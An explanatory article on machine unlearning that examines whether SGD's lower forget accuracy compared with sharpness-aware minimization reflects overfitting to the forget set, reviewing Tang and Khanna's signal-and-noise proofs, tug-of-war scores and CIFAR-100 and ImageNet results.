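# Does stochastic gradient descent overfit to the forget set, and does that help machine unlearning?

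## Machine unlearning, forget accuracy and two meanings of overfitting

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. If someone asks a company to delete a photograph that a model has trained on, the company can easily erase the file, but the photograph has also shifted the model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can tell how much of each weight is due to that photograph.

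How well unlearning works depends partly on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) compares the standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with the newer sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SGD often left the model with lower accuracy on the examples it was supposed to forget, but it also lost more accuracy on everything else. Tang and Khanna attribute the lower accuracy on the forgotten examples to SGD overfitting to them, and suggest that overfitting, normally a fault, might be useful here. Judging that suggestion requires knowing what accuracy a model should have on examples it has forgotten, and which of two different meanings of "overfitting" is intended.

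### Why remove examples, and why not just retrain

Privacy is only one motive for unlearning. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) also lists removing data that an attacker has poisoned, copyrighted books, an artist's style, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou et al., 2023) adds outdated records and wrong labels, and points out that the motive changes what counts as success. A developer removing labels that reflect a harmful bias wants the model never to predict them again. When a user withdraws a photograph, the developer wants the model to treat it like one it has never seen.

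An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples to remove, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The surest way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Because this retrained model can carry none of that influence, researchers use it as the reference for correct unlearning.

Retraining can take a lot of computing time. In *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), retraining a modest network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, took about 43 minutes, while the paper's own unlearning method took under 3 minutes. Forty-three minutes is manageable, but larger models take longer, and *SalUn* omitted the retraining comparison from one experiment on a large image generator because it would have required too much computing power. Retraining would also have to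 be repeated as new unlearning requests arrive. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) states the common view that retraining achieves exact unlearning but is often impractical to repeat for each request.

Most methods therefore start from the original model and try to get close to the retrained one cheaply. "Close" has a formal definition, borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. Training the same network twice with different random seeds gives slightly different weights, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set S of possible weights it requires

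P(retrained model lands in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model lands in S) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. For most methods that work on neural networks nobody knows how small ε and δ are, and researchers fall back on measurements.

The definition concerns removing particular examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues would call "untraining". They keep "unlearning" for the harder job of removing a whole concept or behaviour that the forget set only illustrates. Tang and Khanna remove particular images and leave the categories in place, so the retrained model is the right reference for their experiments.

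### Forget accuracy and the tug-of-war score

The simplest way to evaluate unlearning is to measure the model's accuracy on three sets of data. Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model still labels correctly after unlearning. Retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set, and test accuracy is the share for data that no version of the model trained on. Retain and test accuracy together make up retained utility, which is how useful the model remains after unlearning.

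Forget accuracy usually shouldn't fall to zero, or even to the level of guessing, though newcomers tend to assume it should. When Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the retrained model still labelled about 95% of the removed images correctly. It had learned what cats look like from the cats that remained. The forget set was unseen data for this model, so its accuracy there was close to its test accuracy of about 94%. By contrast, in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a model retrained without one of the ten classes got every image of that class wrong, because it was never trained to predict that label.

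The target for forget accuracy is the retrained model's score, and a method can miss it in either direction. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, a little extra training on the retain set left forget accuracy above 99%, which means the model had forgotten almost nothing. Training on random labels lowered it to about 92%, which is over-forgetting because it is below the retrained model's score. Kurmanji and colleagues warn that over-forgetting can defeat the purpose when the goal is privacy, because unusually bad performance on an image may reveal that someone asked for its removal. An attacker who looks for such traces is attempting membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data.

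Three accuracies are awkward to rank, since one method may win on forgetting and lose on the rest. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, combined them into a tug-of-war score, ToW for short. It multiplies three factors, one for each collection of data, and each factor is 1 minus the gap between the unlearned model and the retrained one. Tang and Khanna use this version:

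ToW = [1 − (retrained − unlearned retain accuracy)] × [1 − (unlearned − retrained forget accuracy)] × [1 − (retrained − unlearned test accuracy)]

With invented numbers:

| | Retrained model | Unlearned model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy | 100% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Forget accuracy | 60% | 70% | 0.90 |
| Test accuracy | 75% | 70% | 0.95 |

The product is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.81. A model that matched the retrained one everywhere would score 1.

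Zhao and colleagues use the absolute value of each gap, which also gives 0.81 on these numbers. Tang and Khanna keep the sign to avoid penalising an unlearned model for beating the retrained one on test data. Keeping the sign also means that a forget accuracy below 60% would raise the score here.

### Two optimisers

Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. SGD takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient at the current weights w, and steps the other way:

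w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the step size. Repeating this update many thousands of times brings the weights to a minimum, where the loss is low and small steps no longer reduce it.

Minima differ in shape. At a sharp minimum the loss is low at one point and climbs steeply on all sides, while at a flat minimum the whole neighbourhood has low loss, so slightly different weights would do nearly as well. Earlier research had linked flatness to better performance on unseen data, and Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, built an optimiser that looks for it. SAM first moves a short distance ρ uphill, to a nearby point where the loss is worse. It computes the gradient there and then applies that gradient to the original weights:

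w ← w − η ∇L(w + v), where v = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

SAM differs from SGD only in where it measures the slope. In a narrow valley, the loss is high even a short way up the wall, so SAM tends not to settle there. Each step needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the work, so Foret and colleagues allowed SGD twice as many passes through the data. SAM still did better. On CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, one network's test error was 18.8% with SGD and 16.5% with SAM. A variant called ASAM adapts the uphill move to the scale of the weights.

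The training optimiser produces the original model, before any removal request, and the unlearning optimiser carries out the removal. The two can differ, and Tang and Khanna tried many combinations, such as training with SGD and then unlearning with SAM. A claim like "SGD forgets more" is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether SGD was used for training or unlearning.

### NegGrad and four other ways to forget

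An optimiser only descends whatever loss it receives, so an unlearning method has to supply a loss whose minimum lies somewhere useful. The method at the centre of Tang and Khanna's analysis is NegGrad, short for negative gradient. Its loss is

α × (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − α) × (average loss on the forget set)

Minimising this quantity trains the model to be right about the retain set and, because of the minus sign, wrong about the forget set. Each step descends the gradient of the retain loss and ascends that of the forget loss. The retain weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. As a rule of thumb, Tang and Khanna set α according to the retain set's share of the training data, which is above 0.9 in their experiments. The retain loss therefore gets most of the weight, but each step draws the same number of examples from both sets. Because the forget set is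 much smaller, the optimiser uses each of its examples more than ten times in one pass through the retain set.

NegGrad's loss does not refer to the retrained model. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering the NegGrad objective long after forget accuracy has fallen below that of a retrained model. The loss on the retain set and the developer's choice of when to stop limit this decline.

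(The name has a rival use. Zhao and colleagues reserve "NegGrad" for ascent on the forget set alone, which badly damages the rest of the model, and call the two-sided version NegGrad+. NegGrad here always means the two-sided version.)

Four other methods appear in the same experiments. Random labelling (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020, *Amnesiac Machine Learning*) gives the forget examples random wrong labels and briefly continues training. SalUn does the same but changes only the weights to which the forget-set loss is most sensitive, by default about half of all the weights. SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. L1-Sparse, from Jia and colleagues, continues training on the retain set alone, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes unimportant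 ones towards zero.

### The memorisation score

Some training examples leave a much deeper mark on a model than others. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers a way to say how deep. A training algorithm memorises an example's label if the model predicts that label after training on the example and would be unlikely to predict it otherwise. As a formula, the memorisation score of an example is

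P(model labels it correctly, trained with it) − P(model labels it correctly, trained without it)

where the probabilities run over the random choices made in training. Suppose that models with a certain photograph in their training data label it correctly 90% of the time, and models without it 20% of the time. The score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Triantafillou and colleagues give an extreme case, a picture of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". A network can fit that label if it trains on the picture. It would never arrive at it from the other data. A clear picture of a cat labelled "cat" scores near zero, since the model gets it right either way.

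Computing the score directly would mean retraining many times without each example in turn, or millions of runs for a data set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with less computation. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compared the models trained on it with those that weren't. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. These were a mix of mislabelled pictures, outliers and genuine but unusual examples. Memorising the unusual examples improves accuracy on similar rare cases in the test data.

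Tang and Khanna used these published scores to build three forget sets, with high, medium and low memorisation, each about 5% of the training data. The scores give a rough idea of how far forget accuracy should drop. If every example in a forget set had a score like that of the photograph above, correct unlearning would lower forget accuracy from about 90% to about 20%, or further if the examples had helped the model classify one another. If every example scored near zero, forget accuracy should hardly change.

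The memorisation score depends on both the example and the training algorithm, so the same photograph may score 0.7 under one optimiser and 0.5 under another. Feldman and Zhang's published scores describe their own training runs, and do not measure how much a model trained with SAM has memorised.

### Two things called overfitting to the forget set

Overfitting usually means that a model's loss keeps falling on the training data while rising on unseen data, because the model is fitting the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. When applied to a forget set, the word can describe two events that happen at different times and change forget accuracy in opposite directions.

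One kind of overfitting happens during the original training, when the forget examples are still ordinary training data. The model may memorise them, including any peculiar labels, which raises its accuracy on them. The memorisation score measures this overfitting, which depends on the training optimiser.

The other kind of overfitting happens during unlearning. The objective on the forget set has changed sign, so fitting it closely means getting those examples wrong. Overfitting in this sense lowers forget accuracy and may also make the model worse on similar examples in the retain set. This depends on the unlearning optimiser, the retain weight and the number of steps.

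A drop in forget accuracy need not mean that memorisation has been undone. The original model predicts "chair" for the cat labelled "chair" because it memorised the label, whereas a retrained model would predict "cat". NegGrad lowers the probability of "chair", and if the model then predicts "cat", it matches the retrained model. For the clear picture of a cat labelled "cat", there was almost no memorisation to undo, and the retrained model would still predict "cat". NegGrad lowers the probability of "cat" anyway, and if that probability falls far enough, the model predicts "dog". Forget accuracy counts both changes as equally good forgetting, but the second is over-forgetting.

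When Tang and Khanna write that SGD "overfits more" to the forget set and so reaches lower forget accuracy, they mean that it fits the reversed objective more closely. Memorising the forget set during the original training could not by itself produce this result, because it raises forget accuracy. It might still contribute indirectly if memorised examples were easier to unlearn. Whether they are is a separate question, as is whether SGD memorises more than SAM. Testing for an indirect effect requires changing the training optimiser while keeping the unlearning optimiser fixed.

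## The view that SGD forgets more because it overfits to the forget set

A network can start to mislabel a picture in two ways. It may respond less strongly to the features of the whole class, in which case it will mislabel many other pictures too. Or it may change only its response to details peculiar to that picture, which barely affects how it labels others. Overfitting causes the second kind of change, so overfitting to the forget set could remove examples precisely. Tang and Khanna support this idea with a simplified mathematical model of image classification, in which they can track the two kinds of change separately.

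### Signal and noise

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, had already used nearly the same model to explain SAM's advantage in ordinary training. Each image has a label y, either +1 or −1, and consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch, in a random position, holds the signal yφ, which reveals the class because φ is the same in every image. The other patches all hold the same random noise vector ξᵢ, which differs from image to image. In a photograph of a cat, the signal might be an ear and the noise the carpet behind it.

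The network has two layers. The first has m filters for each class, and each filter is a list of d adjustable numbers. A filter computes its dot product with every patch, which measures how well the two match, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer stays fixed and averages the outputs for each class, and the network predicts the class with the higher average. A filter is "on" for a patch when their dot product is positive, and gradient descent can change a filter only through patches for which it is on.

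At any point in training, a filter w is a sum of three parts:

w = w₀ + jκ φ/‖φ‖² + (1/(P − 1)) Σᵢ ζᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

Here w₀ is the random starting value and j is the filter's class, +1 or −1. The signal coefficient κ measures how much the filter has learned about φ, and the noise coefficient ζᵢ measures how much it has learned about the noise in image i. When d is large, two random vectors are almost at right angles, so changing ζᵢ alters the filter's response to image i and to hardly any other image.

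Correct unlearning gives a model the same signal and noise coefficients as retraining without the forget set. The retrained model never trains on the noise of a forget example, so its noise coefficient for that example is zero. If the forget set is small, its signal coefficient is about as large as the original model's.

### How SAM avoids learning noise

In this model, SGD learns signal and noise at comparable rates. SAM learns much less noise in early training because of its uphill move. When a filter of the correct class is on for the noise ξₖ in image k, its response to ξₖ helps the network reach the right answer, so weakening that response would raise the loss. SAM's uphill move therefore subtracts some of ξₖ from the filter. If the move is long enough, the filter's dot product with ξₖ drops below zero and the filter switches off for this noise. SAM takes its gradient at the shifted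 point, where a filter that is off contributes nothing, so the actual update adds nothing to ζₖ.

Chen and colleagues prove this by showing that the dot product never exceeds 1/(4(P − 1)) in early training, while the uphill move, with a suitable radius, lowers it by more than that, so the move makes it negative. The move doesn't remove the signal in the same way because the signal occurs with both signs. A filter that is off for φ is on for −φ, so after the move it still receives the signal from the images of one class.

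Under SGD the noise coefficients can grow to the order of log d, while under SAM they stay below a constant during this stage. This difference affects test error. To do well on unseen images, SGD needs a signal whose strength grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, while SAM needs only a signal above a fixed strength, up to logarithmic factors. If patches had sixteen times as many numbers, SGD would need a signal twice as strong and SAM would need roughly the same signal. Chen and colleagues call overfitting "benign" when a network that fits its training data completely still does nearly as well as possible on new data, and "harmful" when it doesn't.

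### What changes for a forget example

Under NegGrad, which uses a retain weight α, SAM's uphill move raises the combined objective for both the retain and forget sets. For a retain example, this move still worsens the prediction, and the filters switch off as before. For a forget example, the sign is reversed, so the objective is higher when the network classifies the example correctly. The uphill move therefore adds some of ξₖ to the correct-class filters. Filters that were on stay on, and SAM updates them much as SGD would.

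This is Lemma 3.1 in Tang and Khanna. Their proof writes out the dot product between SAM's move and ξₖ as a sum over all the patches in the batch. The terms come in three sizes, where σ² is the variance of the noise and logarithmic factors are left out:

- ξₖ with itself gives a term of order σ²d.
- ξₖ with the noise of another image gives at most order σ²√d.
- ξₖ with the signal gives at most order σ‖φ‖.

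When d is large, the term that pairs ξₖ with itself outweighs the others. Its factor is −α if image k is in the retain set and +(1 − α) if it is in the forget set, and the lemma follows from this difference in sign.

Corollary 3.3.1 follows from the lemma and gives upper bounds on how much noise each optimiser fits during unlearning. O(log d) means at most a constant multiple of log d, and O(1) means at most a constant.

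| Unlearning optimiser | Noise of retain examples | Noise of forget examples |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | O(log d) | O(log d) |
| SAM | O(1) | O(log d) |

The signal coefficient keeps growing under both optimisers if α is large enough. Two theorems describe test error as β, the retain set's share of the training data, approaches 1, assuming that α is at least β. If the signal is above the threshold that SGD needs, test error is small under both optimisers. If the signal is weaker, SGD's test error is at least 0.1, while SAM's is still small even though SAM now overfits harmfully to the forget set.

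In the strong-signal case, the proofs conclude that the network correctly classifies nearly all new images resembling the retain set and misclassifies nearly all new images resembling the forget set. These conclusions contradict each other, because the proofs also treat both sets as samples from one distribution. The result for β near 1 still holds, because the forget set has almost no weight there.

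For removing an abstract concept, Tang and Khanna still want an optimiser that generalises, because the model must also forget the concept in images outside the forget set. But privacy rules may require the removal of exact samples, and there they think a tendency to overfit can help. The signal-and-noise model explains why: changing ζₖ affects almost only image k, whereas lowering κ damages every image. Their method, Sharp MinMax, deliberately overfits one part of the network to the forget set.

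### Erasing a memory and learning the wrong label

Ascending the loss on a forget example changes two groups of filters. It weakens the correct-class filters' response to the example's noise, which undoes memorisation from the original training. It also strengthens the response of any wrong-class filters that are on for that noise, which amounts to memorising the picture under the wrong label. (Tang and Khanna's verbal explanation has these directions the other way round. The derivative of the loss is negative, and with that sign their formulas give the directions described here.)

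Lemma 3.1 concerns only the correct-class filters. Once such a filter's dot product with the noise falls below zero, the filter switches off and the example no longer changes it. One would also expect a response of about zero from a retrained model. The lemma therefore shows that SAM can erase a memorised picture much as SGD can. Erasing such a picture is the purpose of unlearning and can hardly be called overfitting.

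*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) similarly describes gradient ascent as a way to reduce overfitting to the example being removed. The paper studies linear classifiers and two-layer networks trained on nearly orthogonal examples. After long training, the weights are close, up to scale, to a sum with one term per training example. The gradient of the loss on an example points along that example's term, so a single ascent step of the right length roughly cancels the term and leaves the others nearly intact. Melamed and colleagues prove that the result is close in direction to an approximate solution of the training problem for the remaining data. For a linear classifier, the exact solution is unique, so the unlearned model is close to the retrained one. A two-layer network may have several solutions, so being close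 to one of them is necessary but not sufficient for matching a retrained model.

Their result depends on the length of the step, because a longer step would leave a negative trace of the example instead of none. NegGrad takes many steps (Tang and Khanna ran it for ten passes through the retain set), so it can go past the point where the example's influence is gone.

Overfitting beyond that point must involve the wrong-class filters, and the calculation behind Lemma 3.1 gives the opposite result for them. A stronger wrong-class response lowers the NegGrad objective on a forget example, so SAM's uphill move weakens that response and pushes the filters towards switching off. SAM would then resist learning the wrong label from a picture's private details, while SGD would not. This would be a reason for SGD to overfit more, although Tang and Khanna do not give it.

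The effect may be small, however. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the update from a forget example had a weight (1 − α) of 0.01, compared with 0.99 for a retain example. Ordinary training also weakens the wrong-class response to each training picture, so few of these filters may still be active when unlearning begins.

### Whether overfitting explains the lower forget accuracy

Tang and Khanna write in their theoretical discussion that SAM overfits to the forget set "as much as SGD", but in discussing their experiments they write that SGD's lower forget accuracy agrees with the theory because SGD "overfits more". The proofs support only the first statement. The proof for SAM reuses SGD's bounds for the forget set, so it gives no reason to expect different forget accuracy. Even a larger bound for SGD wouldn't show that SGD overfits more, since a bound limits how much noise an optimiser can fit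 and doesn't establish how much it does fit.

A simpler explanation is that SAM learns the signal more strongly than SGD. The prediction for a forget example depends on the example's own noise and the signal it shares with the retain set. Suppose that after unlearning, the noise contributes −2 to the correct label's score under both optimisers, while the signal contributes 1.5 under SGD and 2.5 under SAM. The totals are −0.5 and +0.5, so the network misclassifies the example after SGD but not after SAM, even though both overfit to the forget set equally. Tang and Khanna argue separately that SAM learns the signal faster during unlearning.

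SGD fits more of the noise in the retain set, which could add to the difference. On any other image, this fitted noise randomly disturbs the network's output. That would lower accuracy on both forget examples and test images, even if SGD had learned nothing more about the forget set in particular.

If SAM preserves the signal better, it should have higher retain, forget and test accuracy all at once. The CIFAR-100 results for medium-memorisation examples fit this pattern. Starting from a model trained with SGD, NegGrad gave:

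| Unlearning optimiser | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 93.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| SAM | 98.9% | 80.1% | 72.2% |

For highly memorised examples, forget accuracy was 12.9% with SGD and 19.0% with SAM, a much smaller gap. SAM removed the memorised labels nearly as thoroughly as SGD did, in keeping with Lemma 3.1. If SGD's advantage came from fitting private details, one would expect the gap to be widest for these pictures, because their labels depend most on such details. The gap was instead wide for pictures that a network can often label from what it has learned elsewhere, where preserving the signal makes more difference.

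This comparison is only suggestive, because real photographs do not divide neatly into signal and noise, and the two forget sets differ in other ways. Tang and Khanna also have some visual evidence for overfitting. When they mapped the network's internal representations of images, both optimisers had moved the forget examples away from their class, but SGD had also scattered the retain examples more widely. They interpret the scattering as overfitting, though a weakened signal could also cause it.

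Tang and Khanna mapped the loss around the unlearned models and found mixed results. SGD usually ended in a sharper region than SAM, as one would expect if it had overfitted, but with highly memorised examples, NegGrad with SGD produced a flatter landscape. They suggest that unlearning may itself act as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting, but leave the question open.

Tang and Khanna used the same α for both optimisers, which leaves SAM with more of the signal if it learns the signal faster. A more direct test would lower α for SAM until its retain and test accuracy matched SGD's, and then compare forget accuracy. If the gap in forget accuracy disappeared, the signal would explain it, but a remaining gap would favour overfitting.

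Synthetic data would allow an even closer test, because the researcher knows φ and every ξᵢ and can calculate the coefficients from the weights. Chen and colleagues trained networks with ten filters on 20 artificial images, with patches of 1,000 to 20,000 numbers. Adding a forget set to such an experiment would show which optimiser changes the noise coefficients more, and whether those coefficients stop changing when they reach zero.

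### Where unlearning departs from the assumptions

Chen and colleagues proved their result about SAM for the early stage of training, starting from small random weights. During that stage, no noise coefficient exceeds 1/12, and the derivative of the loss, whose size determines how strongly an example affects the weight update, stays between −0.7 and −0.3. After that stage, the training procedure in their theorem switches from SAM to SGD.

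Unlearning starts from a fully trained network. If the network is confident and correct about an example, the derivative is close to zero, and after training with SGD the noise coefficients may be of order log d. Tang and Khanna describe unlearning as an extension of the later stage, but their proof of Lemma 3.1 relies on bounds from the early stage. The change of sign for forget examples depends little on those bounds, but SAM's ability to switch off filters for retain examples depends on them heavily, because the uphill move has to outweigh a response that may have grown much larger by the end of training. The O(1) entry in the table above is therefore less certain than the contrast between the forget and retain sets.

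The proof of the lemma also assumes that the retain and forget gradients have the same norm, because both sets come from the same data. This is plausible at the start for a random forget set. But the main experiments use forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-100 images or 60,000 ImageNet images, chosen to differ in memorisation, and there is little reason to expect a set of mislabelled and unusual images to produce the same gradients as the rest of the data. Smaller experiments with random forget sets, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), supported the same general conclusions about SAM. The choice of examples may therefore not matter much for the overall comparison, but it does matter when the theory is used to explain differences between highly memorised and ordinary examples.

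### The threshold for the retain weight

The assumption of equal gradients returns when Tang and Khanna work out how large α must be for the signal to keep growing. Their answer is

α ≥ |R| / (|R| + |F|)

where |R| and |F| are the numbers of retain and forget examples. The derivation compares how much the two sets contribute to the signal coefficient in one pass through the retain set. NegGrad goes through the forget set |R|/|F| times in that pass, so Tang and Khanna multiply its contribution by this factor. They then set the expected sum of gradients over the retain set equal to the expected sum over a single pass through the forget set, citing the earlier argument that gradients in the two sets should not differ. Cancelling the sums leaves α ≥ (1 − α)|R|/|F|, which rearranges to the threshold.

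The two sums have different numbers of terms, so they cannot be equal if the gradients are equal for each example. Take 45,000 retain examples and 5,000 forget examples, which by the formula require α of at least 0.9. One pass uses each retain example once and each forget example nine times, so each set supplies 45,000 gradients. If every gradient has the same size g, the condition for the signal to grow is

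45,000 × α × g ≥ 45,000 × (1 − α) × g

and it holds whenever α is at least 0.5. The relative sizes of the sets have dropped out, as one would expect from an objective that averages the loss over each set. To arrive at 0.9, the gradient on each forget example would have to be nine times as large as on each retain example.

The error does not by itself undermine the two theorems on test error, because they assume an α above the higher threshold, which is more than enough when gradients are equal. But the error means that the formula is not the minimum retain weight that Tang and Khanna present it as.

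In practice the gradients do not stay equal, so the formula can give too low a value. In the model, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is −1/(1 + eᶻ), where z is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. For a retain example with z = 5, the derivative is about −0.007. For a forget example that gradient ascent has driven to z = −5, it is about −0.993, roughly 150 times as large. With α at 0.99, the retain example has 99 times the weight, but the forget example's weighted derivative is still about one and a half times as large.

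On CIFAR-100, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.93, and Tang and Khanna found that unlearning began to fail at values of α above this. They infer that the necessary retain weight depends on more than the relative sizes of the two sets, and suggest signal strength as another factor. Growing gradients on the forget set could also explain the failure.

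## The view that an optimiser which memorises less unlearns better

The retain weight α that NegGrad needs also depends on how quickly the optimiser learns from the retain set. If SAM learns the shared signal faster than SGD, it can preserve what the model knows with a smaller α and put more weight on forgetting. Tang and Khanna make this argument in the same paper where they defend overfitting, but this argument favours SAM, which fits less noise and so should do less damage while it forgets.

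### The signal surplus

During one pass through the retain set, the retain examples raise a filter's signal coefficient by

Δκ = (η‖φ‖² / m) × α × |R| × g

Here η is the step size, m is the number of filters per class, |R| is the number of retain examples, and g is the average size of the loss derivative, counted as zero whenever the filter is off. According to Lemma 3.4, this increase is larger under SAM than under SGD by a factor of order ‖φ‖², for the same φ and α. Tang and Khanna call the extra learning a signal surplus.

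A surplus would allow a lower α. At α = 0.99, NegGrad gives the retain set 99 times the weight of the forget set. Suppose SAM learned the signal from the retain set three times as fast as SGD, while the forget set eroded it at the same rate under both. SAM could then protect the signal with a ratio of 33, or an α of about 0.97, which nearly triples the weight on forgetting.

The proof does not establish the size of the surplus. It squares the ratio of the signal strengths that SGD and SAM need for low test error, and treats the result as a ratio of learning speeds. But if φ, α and the retain set are the same for both optimisers, everything in the formula cancels except g, and the proof does not compare g under SAM with g under SGD.

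g might plausibly be larger under SAM. SGD can fit a picture by fitting its noise, and once the network is confident about that picture, the loss derivative is close to zero and little gradient remains to strengthen the signal. SAM fits less of the noise, so it can learn from the signal for longer.

Tang and Khanna conclude that SGD needs an α larger than SAM's by the same factor, of order ‖φ‖². This cannot be right for strong signals, because their theorems assume that α lies between 0.5 and 1, so SGD's α can be at most twice SAM's. They also bound the difference between the two values by a multiple of √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples. Since they assume that d exceeds n², this bound is far above 1 and doesn't restrict the difference. This leaves only the prediction that SAM should tolerate a lower α than SGD, with no reliable estimate of how much lower.

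### Lowering the retain weight

Tang and Khanna tested this prediction on CIFAR-100 by lowering α for several pairings of training and unlearning optimiser. The tug-of-war score (ToW) dropped soonest and furthest when they used SGD for both training and unlearning, and dropped least when they used ASAM for both.

The result agrees with the lemma, but a faster-growing signal is only one possible cause. SGD also fits more of the noise in the retain set, which alone could make it more fragile. Tolerating a low α also does not guarantee a better unlearned model. A developer would want to know the best score each optimiser can reach at any α, but the main experiments fix α at 0.99 for CIFAR-100 and 0.989 for ImageNet.

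### Scores by method

Even at a fixed α, SAM and ASAM raised the average score of every method. The table shows ToW as a percentage, averaged over the high-, medium- and low-memorisation forget sets. All the original models were trained with SGD, and the columns give the optimiser used for unlearning.

| Method | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, ASAM | ImageNet, SGD | ImageNet, ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
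| NegGrad | 81.8 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Random labelling | 75.1 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| SalUn | 74.9 | 84.6 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| L1-Sparse | 62.0 | 67.1 | – | – |
| SCRUB | 49.1 | 73.8 | – | – |

With SAM instead of ASAM, NegGrad reached 83.5 on CIFAR-100.

SCRUB's large gain comes entirely from one forget set. On the low-memorisation examples, SCRUB with SGD wrecked the model and scored 12.7, while ASAM scored 97.6. SGD scored higher on the other two sets. NegGrad's average also hides large differences:

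| Data and unlearning optimiser | High memorisation | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SGD | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100, SAM | 81.3 | 75.1 | 94.2 |
| ImageNet, SGD | 78.8 | 84.2 | 88.5 |
| ImageNet, SAM | 77.9 | 83.0 | 92.8 |

SAM's biggest gains are on the low-memorisation sets, where there is almost nothing to forget. On CIFAR-100, a retrained model still labels nearly all of these examples correctly, so leaving the original model unchanged would score about 100. SAM does better here because it disturbs the model less. On the sets where forgetting should make a difference, SAM beats SGD in only one of four comparisons. On the medium CIFAR-100 set, it scores eight points lower than SGD because it leaves forget accuracy much higher.

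The results for SalUn, random labelling and L1-Sparse are stronger evidence for this view, since ASAM improved all three on every CIFAR-100 forget set. However, L1-Sparse trains only on the retain set, so its gain may just be SAM's usual advantage in ordinary training.

Tang and Khanna repeated the unlearning with three random seeds, keeping the original and retrained models fixed. On CIFAR-100, SalUn improved from 76.1 ± 1.5 with SGD to 83.8 ± 0.9 with ASAM (± values are standard deviations). That gain is much too large to be explained by the choice of seed. NegGrad improved from 82.8 ± 1.1 to 84.0 ± 0.9, which could easily be chance with so few runs. Its improvement on ImageNet is clearer, from 83.5 ± 0.3 with SGD to 84.8 ± 0.0 with ASAM. These figures don't measure how much the scores would vary with a different original model.

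The NegGrad gain was larger when Tang and Khanna blurred the CIFAR-100 images (74.2 to 79.3), but only about half a point when they switched the network to a vision transformer. In the smaller CIFAR-10 experiments, SAM helped in all but two cases.

They also compared the models' outputs with those of retrained models, using a statistical distance between the margins by which each model scores the correct label above the others. With NegGrad and an original model trained with SGD, SAM reduced the average distance from 0.097 to 0.083. The improvement again came mostly from the retain and test data, where SAM brought the outputs closer to the retrained models', but it left them further away on the high- and medium-memorisation forget sets.

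### Starting from a model that memorised less

All the scores above change the unlearning optimiser. If memorising less during training also makes a model easier to unlearn, changing the training optimiser should help too. Tang and Khanna ran NegGrad with plain SGD on models from four training optimisers, including ASAM with a small and a large radius for its uphill move:

| Training optimiser | CIFAR-100 ToW | ImageNet ToW |
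|---|---|---|
| SGD | 81.8 | 83.8 |
| ASAM, radius 0.1 | 84.8 | 83.0 |
| ASAM, radius 1.0 | 80.4 | 84.1 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 72.8 | 83.7 |

On CIFAR-100, training with SAM lowered the ToW score by nine points, and on ImageNet no optimiser made much difference. The comparison is slightly unfair to the SAM-trained models, because ToW measures all four models against the same retrained reference. Even so, these scores give little support to the idea that a model trained to memorise less is generally easier to unlearn.

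### Separation and flatness

Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning is harder when a network represents the forget and retain examples in similar ways, which they call entanglement. Their measure divides the spread within the two groups by the distance between the groups' averages. It showed no clear difference between SGD and ASAM, so Tang and Khanna added another based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one group must move to match the other. They subtract this distance from 1 so that a lower score means better separation.

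Before unlearning, the average Wasserstein score was 63.0% for the SGD-trained model and 59.2% for the ASAM-trained one. After NegGrad, with the same optimiser used for training and unlearning, the scores were 53.5% and 52.4%. The ASAM-trained model was therefore better separated at the start, but most of the difference disappeared during unlearning. The better separation did not make unlearning with plain SGD easier either. The ASAM-trained model is the one in the table above that scored 80.4 against 81.8.

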